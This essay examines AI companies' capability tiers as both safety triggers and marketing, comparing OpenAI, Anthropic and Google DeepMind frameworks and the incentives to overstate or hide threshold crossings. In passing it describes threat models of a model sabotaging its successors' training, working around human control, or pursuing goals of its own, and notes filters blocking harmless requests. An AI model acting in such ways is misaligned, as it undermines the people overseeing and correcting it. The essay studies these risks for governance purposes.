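# AI capability tiers as safety triggers and as marketing: how to judge a company's claim

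## What capability tiers are and how they came to serve two purposes

A capability tier is a named level of what an AI model can do, usually in an area where the skill could cause great harm, such as biology or hacking. Several AI companies have published documents that define such tiers and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had become its first model to reach Critical, the highest tier in its scheme, for cybersecurity. The company described weeks of delay and a set of new protections, and said Astra would be available soon. The launch began two days later. In the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI presented the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", listed a perfect score on a hacking benchmark among its achievements, and repeated further down that it meets the Critical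 threshold. Security officers could reasonably read these announcements as a warning, and prospective customers could reasonably read them as a recommendation.

### The promise behind a tier, and the tests

A tier rests on a conditional promise called an if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer whose author helped develop the idea, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, delaying release or further development if it needs the time. In the primer's example, a model could coach a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that coaching. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely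 to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can undo the safety training. A company that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

The primer's word for the capability in the "if" half is "tripwire". Companies more often speak of thresholds, and a safety threshold in this sense is the point at which a model reaches a tier and the company must keep its promise. This kind of promise appeals partly because people who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on it. Someone who doubts that the capability will ever arrive can sign up too, expecting to do little more than some testing.

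A company sets out its thresholds and responses in a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

Nobody can run the ideal test of whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company would have to recruit reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise, give them the model and basic equipment, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. The Carnegie Endowment describes a range of substitutes. Some are laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which take months and cost a lot. Cheaper substitutes include written questions about chemistry and biology, and most dangerous-capability tests in 2024 were of this simple kind.

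Companies deliberately make the simple tests easier than the real task. A model that fails one very probably can't do the real task, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and the company then has to either run harder ones or apply the tier's safeguards without knowing whether the model belongs there, which is called a precautionary designation. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote on the policy's web page that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like.

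Even a model's failure on a test shows little if the testers didn't try hard to get its best performance. This work, called elicitation, can involve prompting, extra training or access to tools, and it is easy to skimp on. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Tests can also overestimate a model's ability if it saw the answers during training. OpenAI worried that this might explain Astra's perfect score and built a second test from more recent software flaws.

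The public learns of the results mainly through two kinds of document, system cards and risk reports. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a company publishes with a model. OpenAI held back much of the detail about Astra for the system card, so for two days the public had the Critical label and a selection of results without the full account. Anthropic introduced risk reports in February 2026. They appear periodically and assess the overall risk from the company's models, including some that only its own staff use. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a risk report should bring together what the models can do, how that could lead to harm and what protections are in force, and should give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risk.

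### From GPT-2 to a dozen frameworks

Companies were withholding models as dangerous, and drawing attention to them by doing so, before any of these frameworks existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company's announcement, described samples of "unprecedented quality" and included a table of record scores. It listed good uses, such as writing assistants and better speech recognition, right above the bad ones. OpenAI declined to release the full model, citing fears of fake news, impersonation and automated spam, and ended the section on that decision by saying it was hiring. The company acknowledged that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the work.

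OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version and publishing the full one after nine months. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although a partner institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a survey, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, which suggested that the last step added little danger. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's longer report on the episode, also cited the beneficial uses the company had learned about and its discussions with other groups.

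Some people accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an article by a former OpenAI intern, discusses that accusation, though its author was also "pretty shocked" by how good the text was. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained more specifically that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement, that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed, and that outside researchers had no way to check how dangerous the model was. EFF wrote that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list about the danger. The quiet nine months don't settle the dispute, because misuse might have stayed rare with or without the staged release. But EFF's complaint holds whatever OpenAI's motives were. OpenAI had also named no threshold in advance, so nobody could check the decision against a standard.

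The frameworks filled that second gap. The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 post, had by then co-founded Anthropic. Anthropic borrowed graded levels from the US government's biosafety rules for handling dangerous organisms. Its AI Safety Levels began at ASL-1, for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic's own model, Claude, appeared to be at ASL-2, the level for systems with early signs of dangerous capabilities that were not yet useful to an attacker. ASL-3 meant a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or some low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined. It also addressed a paragraph to customers, assuring them that the policy would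 not disrupt the product and comparing it to safety testing of cars and aircraft.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a grid of risk ratings. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the company would rate each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards, and would release only models rated medium or below. It would stop developing any model still rated critical after safeguards. Google DeepMind introduced its framework, which used "Critical Capability Levels", in 2024. The first version let the company decide case by case which safeguards each level required.

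At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this sort, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve, so a company can have a safety framework without tiers. Only seven included a commitment to proper elicitation.

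The early frameworks were also stricter in form than some of their successors. OpenAI's first version would have stopped work on a model that safeguards could not bring below Critical, while its second calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches that level. Anthropic went further in 2026. It no longer organises its policy around AI Safety Levels, and it separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but the change means that someone who remembers the 2023 promise of a fixed consequence at a fixed level will read too much into a 2026 announcement.

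### Ladders of progress

Some capability scales look like safety tiers but only measure progress. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, grades systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" by comparing them with skilled adults, with "competent" meaning at least as good as the median skilled adult. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most mental work. OpenAI's five-step scale, public since July 2024, runs from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to AI that can do the work of an organisation. The company has also set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026, which it has since reported achieving, and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company has good reason to celebrate reaching any of these milestones, but none of them obliges it to add a safeguard or delay a release.

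The two kinds of scale are often mixed together in public. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* put that line at the top and the Critical designation a few paragraphs below. The designation doesn't confirm that AGI has arrived, though a reader could easily think it does. Critical here refers to the ability to find and exploit software flaws, and a model could be superb at that but mediocre at much else.

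Automated research is a harder case because it appears on both kinds of scale. OpenAI has a target date for its automated researcher. Anthropic's policy treats a very similar ability as a safety threshold, which a model meets if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation would also count. OpenAI's framework tracks "AI self-improvement" as a category of danger. So a lab that reports progress toward automating its research is also reporting progress toward some company's safety threshold, possibly its own, even if it doesn't call it one. One practical way to tell which scale a company is using is to ask what new obligations it has as a result of reaching the tier.

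### Why one label can do both jobs

Safety frameworks use capability levels as a proxy for risk, as *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) notes. This early design choice is much of the reason the tiers serve two purposes. The proxy is sensible because actual risk also depends on who gets access and how good the defences are, which a company can't test nearly as easily as its own model. But a company that reports crossing a capability threshold is also telling customers how capable its model is, which is more likely to attract them than an estimate of deaths per year would be.

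Cybersecurity is where dangerous capabilities and marketable ones overlap most. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A bank's security team would pay to have the zero-days in its systems found, and so would a thief. OpenAI gave this dual use as the reason for both halves of its Astra announcement, saying that the skill helps defenders patch weaknesses and also creates a need for stronger safeguards. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. On 1 September that score was part of the case for the Critical designation. On 3 September it appeared in the opening paragraphs of the launch post, and again in a table where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 70%.

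Most buyers could not have used the tested skill. OpenAI ran the test with its production safeguards off, and the version it launched refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI first gave the stronger functions to a small group of testers, an arrangement usually called restricted access. So OpenAI presumably included the score to sell Astra's general strength, and blocking this particular skill hardly matters for that purpose.

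In biology, the capabilities that trigger safeguards overlap less with those that customers want. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons is roughly a model that can help an undergraduate make a weapon, which no lawful customer wants. But drug companies do want the underlying laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI's launch tables include several life-science tests. In automated research, the capabilities that trigger safeguards and those that customers want are nearly the same, and the first customer is the lab itself.

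Some of this commercial incentive was intended. In 2023, Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which a company could build and sell stronger models only after solving the safety problems, so competition would push companies to develop safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment made the same case a year later. The plan depends on companies being rewarded for their safeguards. If the label alone impresses customers and investors, a company gets part of the reward as soon as it announces the label, before anyone outside has examined the safeguards or the tests.

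## Reading what a tier's definition commits the company to

When a company announces that a model has reached a tier, or stayed below one, the claim depends on a definition that usually fits into a sentence or two of its safety framework. Anyone judging the announcement should look up that definition and find five things:

1. The exact wording, with its version number and date.
2. Which terms an outsider could measure, and which leave room for opinion.
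3. The baseline for comparison, such as the tools of a particular year or whatever rivals currently offer.
4. Who decides whether a model meets the definition, and who can overrule them.
5. What the company has to do if the model meets it, and any clause that lets the company do less.

Readers can easily mistake a company's compliance document for the one that defines its tiers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, but the Preparedness Framework still defines the company's tiers. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

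### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI judged Astra by version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. The framework tracks three areas, and a model can reach Critical in one while staying below High in another. In shortened form, a model reaches each tier if it does the following:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
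| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws | Finds zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems and builds working exploits without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

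Meeting either of the two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity is enough. Parts of them are easy to check. Testers can see whether an exploit works, the software's maker can confirm that it did not know about the flaw, and an observer can count how often a person stepped in. But OpenAI gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened", even though the difference between "reasonably hardened" and "hardened" is part of what separates High from Critical. Its examples of novel operations don't help much, because they are operations that use novel zero-days or novel methods of controlling hacked machines. For Astra, OpenAI described expert tests on one browser and one operating system, alongside its benchmarks, and an outsider can't tell whether that amounts to "many".

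A company's summary can also be looser than its definition. The opening of the same announcement changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps. OpenAI reproduced the original conditions further down.

The fixed baselines are a better feature of this framework. The biology threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, so it doesn't move as other companies' models improve. The self-improvement threshold also has a fixed year, but its wording is weak. If "several months" means six, a lab working at five times the 2024 pace would make two and a half years of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, before it met the condition. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* puts the figure at about three years and adds that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement. The alternative condition,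 a superhuman research scientist, could trigger the tier sooner, though OpenAI doesn't define that either.

OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached a tier. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results. The company sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a tier, but it doesn't list them beside the definitions, and the group also relies on "holistic judgment". Senior management can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

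A model that reaches High can still go on sale once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify how low the probability of such harm must be. The required safeguards differ by area. For High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls, while for High in cybersecurity it requires protection against the model misbehaving when OpenAI uses it widely in-house.

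On paper, the Critical tier has a much harsher consequence. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified any in 2025, as a critic noted at the time in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

In early August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and continued the rest. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that its largest planned training run of one type remained on hold and that it would "evolve" the framework. It restarted a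 large run ten days later and released Astra the week after that. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cites the framework's milder rule, that a Critical model needs safeguards even for internal use.

Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on what counts as specifying a standard. The 1 September announcement set out what safeguards for such a model must cover, including malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. If that was the missing standard, development could continue; otherwise, OpenAI's partial pause fell short of the halt it had promised. The framework doesn't settle this, because it doesn't require the standard to appear in any particular place. The expected update apparently did not come first, since OpenAI applied the 2025 definition to Astra. As of 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page showed no revised framework among the previous month's posts.

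### Anthropic's three areas

Anthropic lists version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July, as current on a page last updated on 2 December 2026. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and high-stakes sabotage, but none for hacking. Anthropic could therefore produce a model with Astra's hacking skills without those skills placing it in any tier.

The policy sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons depends on whether a model can help someone who has an undergraduate's training. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research group GovAI, reaching the weapons thresholds requires Anthropic to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters, access controls and security for the model's weights. Anthropic already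 has these in place, so if a new model reaches the threshold for known weapons, the company must keep them but need not add anything.

The threshold for automated research looks more measurable because it specifies a cost limit for replacing the research staff and a doubled pace of progress. But Anthropic is unlikely to try replacing all its researchers just to test the cost limit. To test whether the pace had doubled because of automation, it would need an agreed measure of AI progress and a way to work out how much of the speed-up automation caused.

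This threshold also need not apply to any one model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November 2026. In an amended share prospectus, the company reported it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. A reader who saw only one of the documents would get the wrong idea.

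The high-stakes sabotage threshold covers a model with such wide access to sensitive systems that it could manipulate how its successors are trained or deployed. This depends partly on which systems Anthropic lets the model use, so the company could cross the threshold by giving an old model new permissions. In version 3.0, the main consequence is that Anthropic must disclose the model's capabilities and how it monitors them. For the automated research threshold, the company must pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that it describes as "ambitious but achievable" rather than as hard commitments.

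Anthropic decides whether a model meets each threshold, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees that decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on Anthropic adding little risk beyond what others already create.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's definitions have become harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the company's framework. For automated research, version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the pace of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without specifying a multiple or which years to compare against. In biology and related areas, "uplift in reference scenarios" replaced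 more specific descriptions of what the model could help to make. In cybersecurity, one shared definition replaced two thresholds that had numerical benchmarks.

The company links its Critical Capability Levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm." It also sets no limit on acceptable risk for its exploratory levels on instrumental reasoning, which concern whether a model could work around human control. Its baseline is partly what "widely available" models can do, so every strong model a rival releases makes the next one look less dangerous.

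Version 3.0 is also vaguer about who decides. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". As for consequences, Google DeepMind says its protections against misuse "may include" the measures it lists. It is more definite about security, matching each level to a published grade of protection against theft and giving its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found only one other company that gave a comparable figure.

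### How Anthropic's wording moved in 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. It also specifies safeguards only one level of capability ahead, instead of two. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry.

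At the same time, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with any mention of cyber operations, which had been a capability under "active assessment" but never a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text and suggest that the company may no longer think these risks are likely to end in catastrophe.

The change to the automated research thresholds is the easiest to misread. The old policy had two thresholds. A model met the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI development. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, which is compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic had already explained the higher threshold in those terms, so the lower threshold is the one that was removed. Its removal also ended the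 requirement to write an "affirmative case", a document showing how the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own.

Anthropic explained in April that version 3.1 settled an ambiguity readers had noticed. The doubling refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not to how much researchers get done. This test is probably harder to meet, because researchers could become twice as productive while a shortage of chips still held back progress. Version 3.1 also made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is much weaker than a promise to pause. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated research among the policy changes since the previous report.

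### Clauses about rivals

All three companies allow themselves to take competitors into account. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that its own change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has hardly any safeguards, and OpenAI makes all of these judgments itself. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, as permission to release a model with critical risk once a rival has released a similar one, and reported that the revised framework split safety experts.

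Anthropic's promise to pause was conditional because of a clause in a footnote, and that clause broadened over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward imminent global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent measures, as long as Anthropic also pressed the US government to act.

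Version 3.0 reversed the arrangement. Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and adopts stronger measures if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards when the cost is comparable, so the comparison can raise its standards as well as lower them. These commitments are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", of the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

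Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies reason this way, one company's lapse can lower the standard for all of them. They also report the reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker protections. Both points seem partly right. But when a commitment depends on what rivals do, readers can't tell what it requires without knowing what those rivals are doing.

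### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at the safety group SaferAI tested how much these documents commit companies to. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and applied them to twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving firm promises higher scores than phrases like "may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

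Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice for every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by borrowing from each other.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantifying their thresholds. No company set a measurable bar for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them, and none scored above 50% for clearly committing to stop work when safeguards fall short. The weakest areas overall were finding risks that nobody has listed yet, where no company scored above 10%, and stating how much risk is acceptable. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

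These scores are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. The researchers also checked whether each framework includes a threshold, but not whether the threshold is in the right place. That helps explain why Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind, although it ranks behind in ratings of wider conduct. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

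Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its framework, and part of its credit for being willing to stop came from a commitment to pause training. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study and lost marks on several criteria. xAI, for instance, replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

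### Learning from experience or moving the line

Companies present revisions like these as learning. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had learned a great deal in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. That is plausible, since nobody had written such a policy before. Some edits, like the clarification in version 3.1, look like ordinary maintenance. Others could be read as either learning or loosening commitments. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that rushing makes tests worse, but it was also loosening a rule it had just broken.

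Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had left the promise to pause in its policy and then used the escape clause, they argue, it would have had a reason to play down the risk it was adding. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company won't keep, and they value the new risk reports. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness. Anthropic argued that the old thresholds had discouraged it from declaring that it had reached them.

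The timing is harder to excuse, because Anthropic dropped the entry-level-researcher threshold two weeks after using it to clear Claude Opus 4.6, with some difficulty, on 10 February 2026. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and in November it declared that it had met the remaining, higher threshold. But under version 3.0 that declaration commits it to pursuing its own roadmap goals, which is far less demanding than a pause.

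xAI's case looks worse. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cybersecurity. The final framework, published that August, had no such thresholds. Stelling and colleagues could find no clear justification for several other changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, whereas Anthropic had explained its rewrite at length.

Outsiders can rarely establish why a company changed a tier's definition, but they can check whether a model already in use would have met the old one. A marked-up comparison of the old and new versions makes this much easier. Anthropic provides one for each of the four small revisions since version 3.0, but its list of versions shows none for 3.0 itself, so readers must compare the two texts by hand to see what that major rewrite removed.

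## Working out which way the company gains from a claim

A company that defines its own capability tiers also decides whether and when to announce that a model has reached one. Before giving the announcement much weight, a reader should work out what the company would have gained or lost by announcing the opposite. The answer can differ between tiers of the same framework, mainly because some require far more expensive safeguards than others.

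### What a company gains and loses by declaring

A company that declares its model has crossed a safety threshold gets free publicity. It can also gain customers, especially if it then offers the model only to selected organisations, because each one that accepts lends the model some of its reputation. Investors learn that they have funded something powerful. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. The company may also gain influence over regulation, since lawmakers who take the danger seriously will want to hear from people who have seen it firsthand.

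The safeguards are the first burden on the company. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments and later led the writing of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, has described the work the ASL-3 protections required. Anthropic had to build filters into its production systems, keep their running costs low, and make sure that partners offering its models on other platforms ran them too. The filters also blocked some harmless requests, so staff had to deal with annoyed customers and decide which ones to exempt.

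A company loses sales when it delays a model, but it can lose more from scrutiny, because a government that believes a model is dangerous has a reason to step in. In June 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time in an initial public offering (IPO), *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) identified the problem as the government's power to shut the company down.

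### One company, two temptations

This example shows how these gains and costs can give the same company opposite incentives. The numbers are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and aren't estimates for any real company. Tier A requires cheap safeguards, while Tier B requires a pause.

| | Tier A | Tier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from declaring | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of safeguards or pause | 20 | 400 |
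| Tempting lie | Declaring a model that hasn't reached the tier | Hiding that a model has reached the tier |
| Penalty if the lie comes out | 200 | 1,000 |
| Lying pays if the chance of exposure is below | 40% | 30% |

Suppose the company's model has not reached Tier A. If the company stays silent, it gains and loses nothing. If it falsely declares the tier, it gains 100 and spends 20, which leaves 80, but it loses 200 if the lie is exposed. At a 40% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is also 80, so the company no longer gains on average by lying.

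If a model really has reached Tier B, the company gains 100 and loses 400 by declaring it honestly, a net loss of 300. It loses nothing at first by hiding it, but faces an expected penalty of 1,000 times the chance of exposure. The company therefore loses less by hiding if the chance of exposure is below 30%.

With a 25% chance of exposure at both tiers, a company that cared only about these numbers would inflate its claim at Tier A and deflate it at Tier B. It would have no reason to deflate at Tier A, where an honest declaration earns 80, or to inflate at Tier B, where a false declaration loses 300 even if nobody finds out. "AI companies exaggerate" and "AI companies play down danger" can therefore both be true of one company in the same year, so a reader has to check which tier a claim concerns.

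The chance of exposure also depends on the wording. Outsiders can hardly prove a precautionary designation false, since it describes only the company's uncertainty. With almost no chance of exposure, a Tier A designation earns the company nearly the full 80. An honest company in doubt would use the same words, so precautionary wording isn't grounds for suspicion, but readers can't tell from the designation alone whether the company is honest.

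### Anthropic's account of the pressure not to declare

Anthropic's old policy contained something close to Tier B. As Williams and Freund explain, reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. Karnofsky has described that incentive from inside the company. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds for weapons and automated research within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection by then against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that so soon without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much.

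Declaring that a model had reached one of those thresholds could therefore have done the company extreme damage, and he saw little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted the pressure gone.

He describes the tier below quite differently. He considers the ASL-3 goal of making models hard to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons demanding but achievable, and he credits the policy with getting many separate teams to work on it. Anthropic activated those protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company can stay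 uncertain in this way for a long time, and throughout it will be tempted to choose whichever conclusion requires less of it.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic, so he is an interested witness. His admission that the company had a reason to skew its risk assessments is more believable because it doesn't flatter Anthropic. But it also served as an argument for dropping a burdensome promise, so it wasn't entirely against the company's interest. His account fits what happened in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, nine months after the rewrite removed the implied pause. But Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal in those nine months, and that alone might explain the declaration.

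The rewrite may have replaced the company's reason to hide a crossing with a reason to declare one falsely. Suppose the cost of declaring at Tier B falls from 400 to 50. An honest declaration now gains the company 50, so it no longer has a reason to hide. But if the penalty for a false declaration is 200, as at Tier A, a false one also benefits the company unless the chance of exposure is at least 25%. The lower cost makes the company more likely to report a crossing, but it also makes the report weaker evidence that a crossing happened. Outside checks therefore matter more after such a change, but Williams and Freund point out that the new risk reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting.

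### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, doesn't commit the speaker to anything and can't be checked. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when two friends arrange where to meet. It is uninformative when the speaker would say the same thing whatever the truth was. A company that profits when its AI sounds powerful is in roughly that position with its customers.

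The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* argues that both companies give up nothing by publishing safety papers and calling for international coordination, and that their real commitments are IPO filings and model launches. It also allows that the companies may believe the risks are real and want rules that would bind their competitors equally.

A public warning reaches customers and governments at the same time, so an exaggeration that impresses a customer might also persuade a regulator to intervene. That risk keeps the company somewhat more honest than it would be in a private sales meeting, though how much depends on whether regulators act on what they hear.

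Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) explains when an action can be more convincing than words. In his model, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able applicants find it easier to get a degree. If the degree is hard enough for everyone else, only able applicants will get one, and employers can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful. The action has to be harder for someone who is bluffing than for someone who isn't, so difficulty alone isn't enough.

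Williams and Freund think a unilateral pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that it could have spurred others to act. They expect a much weaker reaction to a risk report in which the company finds the danger unacceptable but justifies release anyway. Karnofsky, by contrast, expected a pause in the politics of early 2026 to make Anthropic look deluded and to help its rivals raise money and recruit.

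The two sides agree that pausing is expensive but disagree about what the audience knows. In Spence's signalling model, employers know what a degree costs and who finds it easy. Policymakers watching an AI company pause may not know whether it stopped out of fear, because the training run was failing, or because it had run out of money. Outsiders had the same difficulty with OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August, since they couldn't see how much the paused work was worth.

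### Does restricted access cost the company anything?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, not the general public. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the company's reason as the model's "large increase in capabilities". Leaving aside whether tests supported that claim, the decision looks like a costly signal, because the company chose to sell to a few organisations when it could have sold to everyone.

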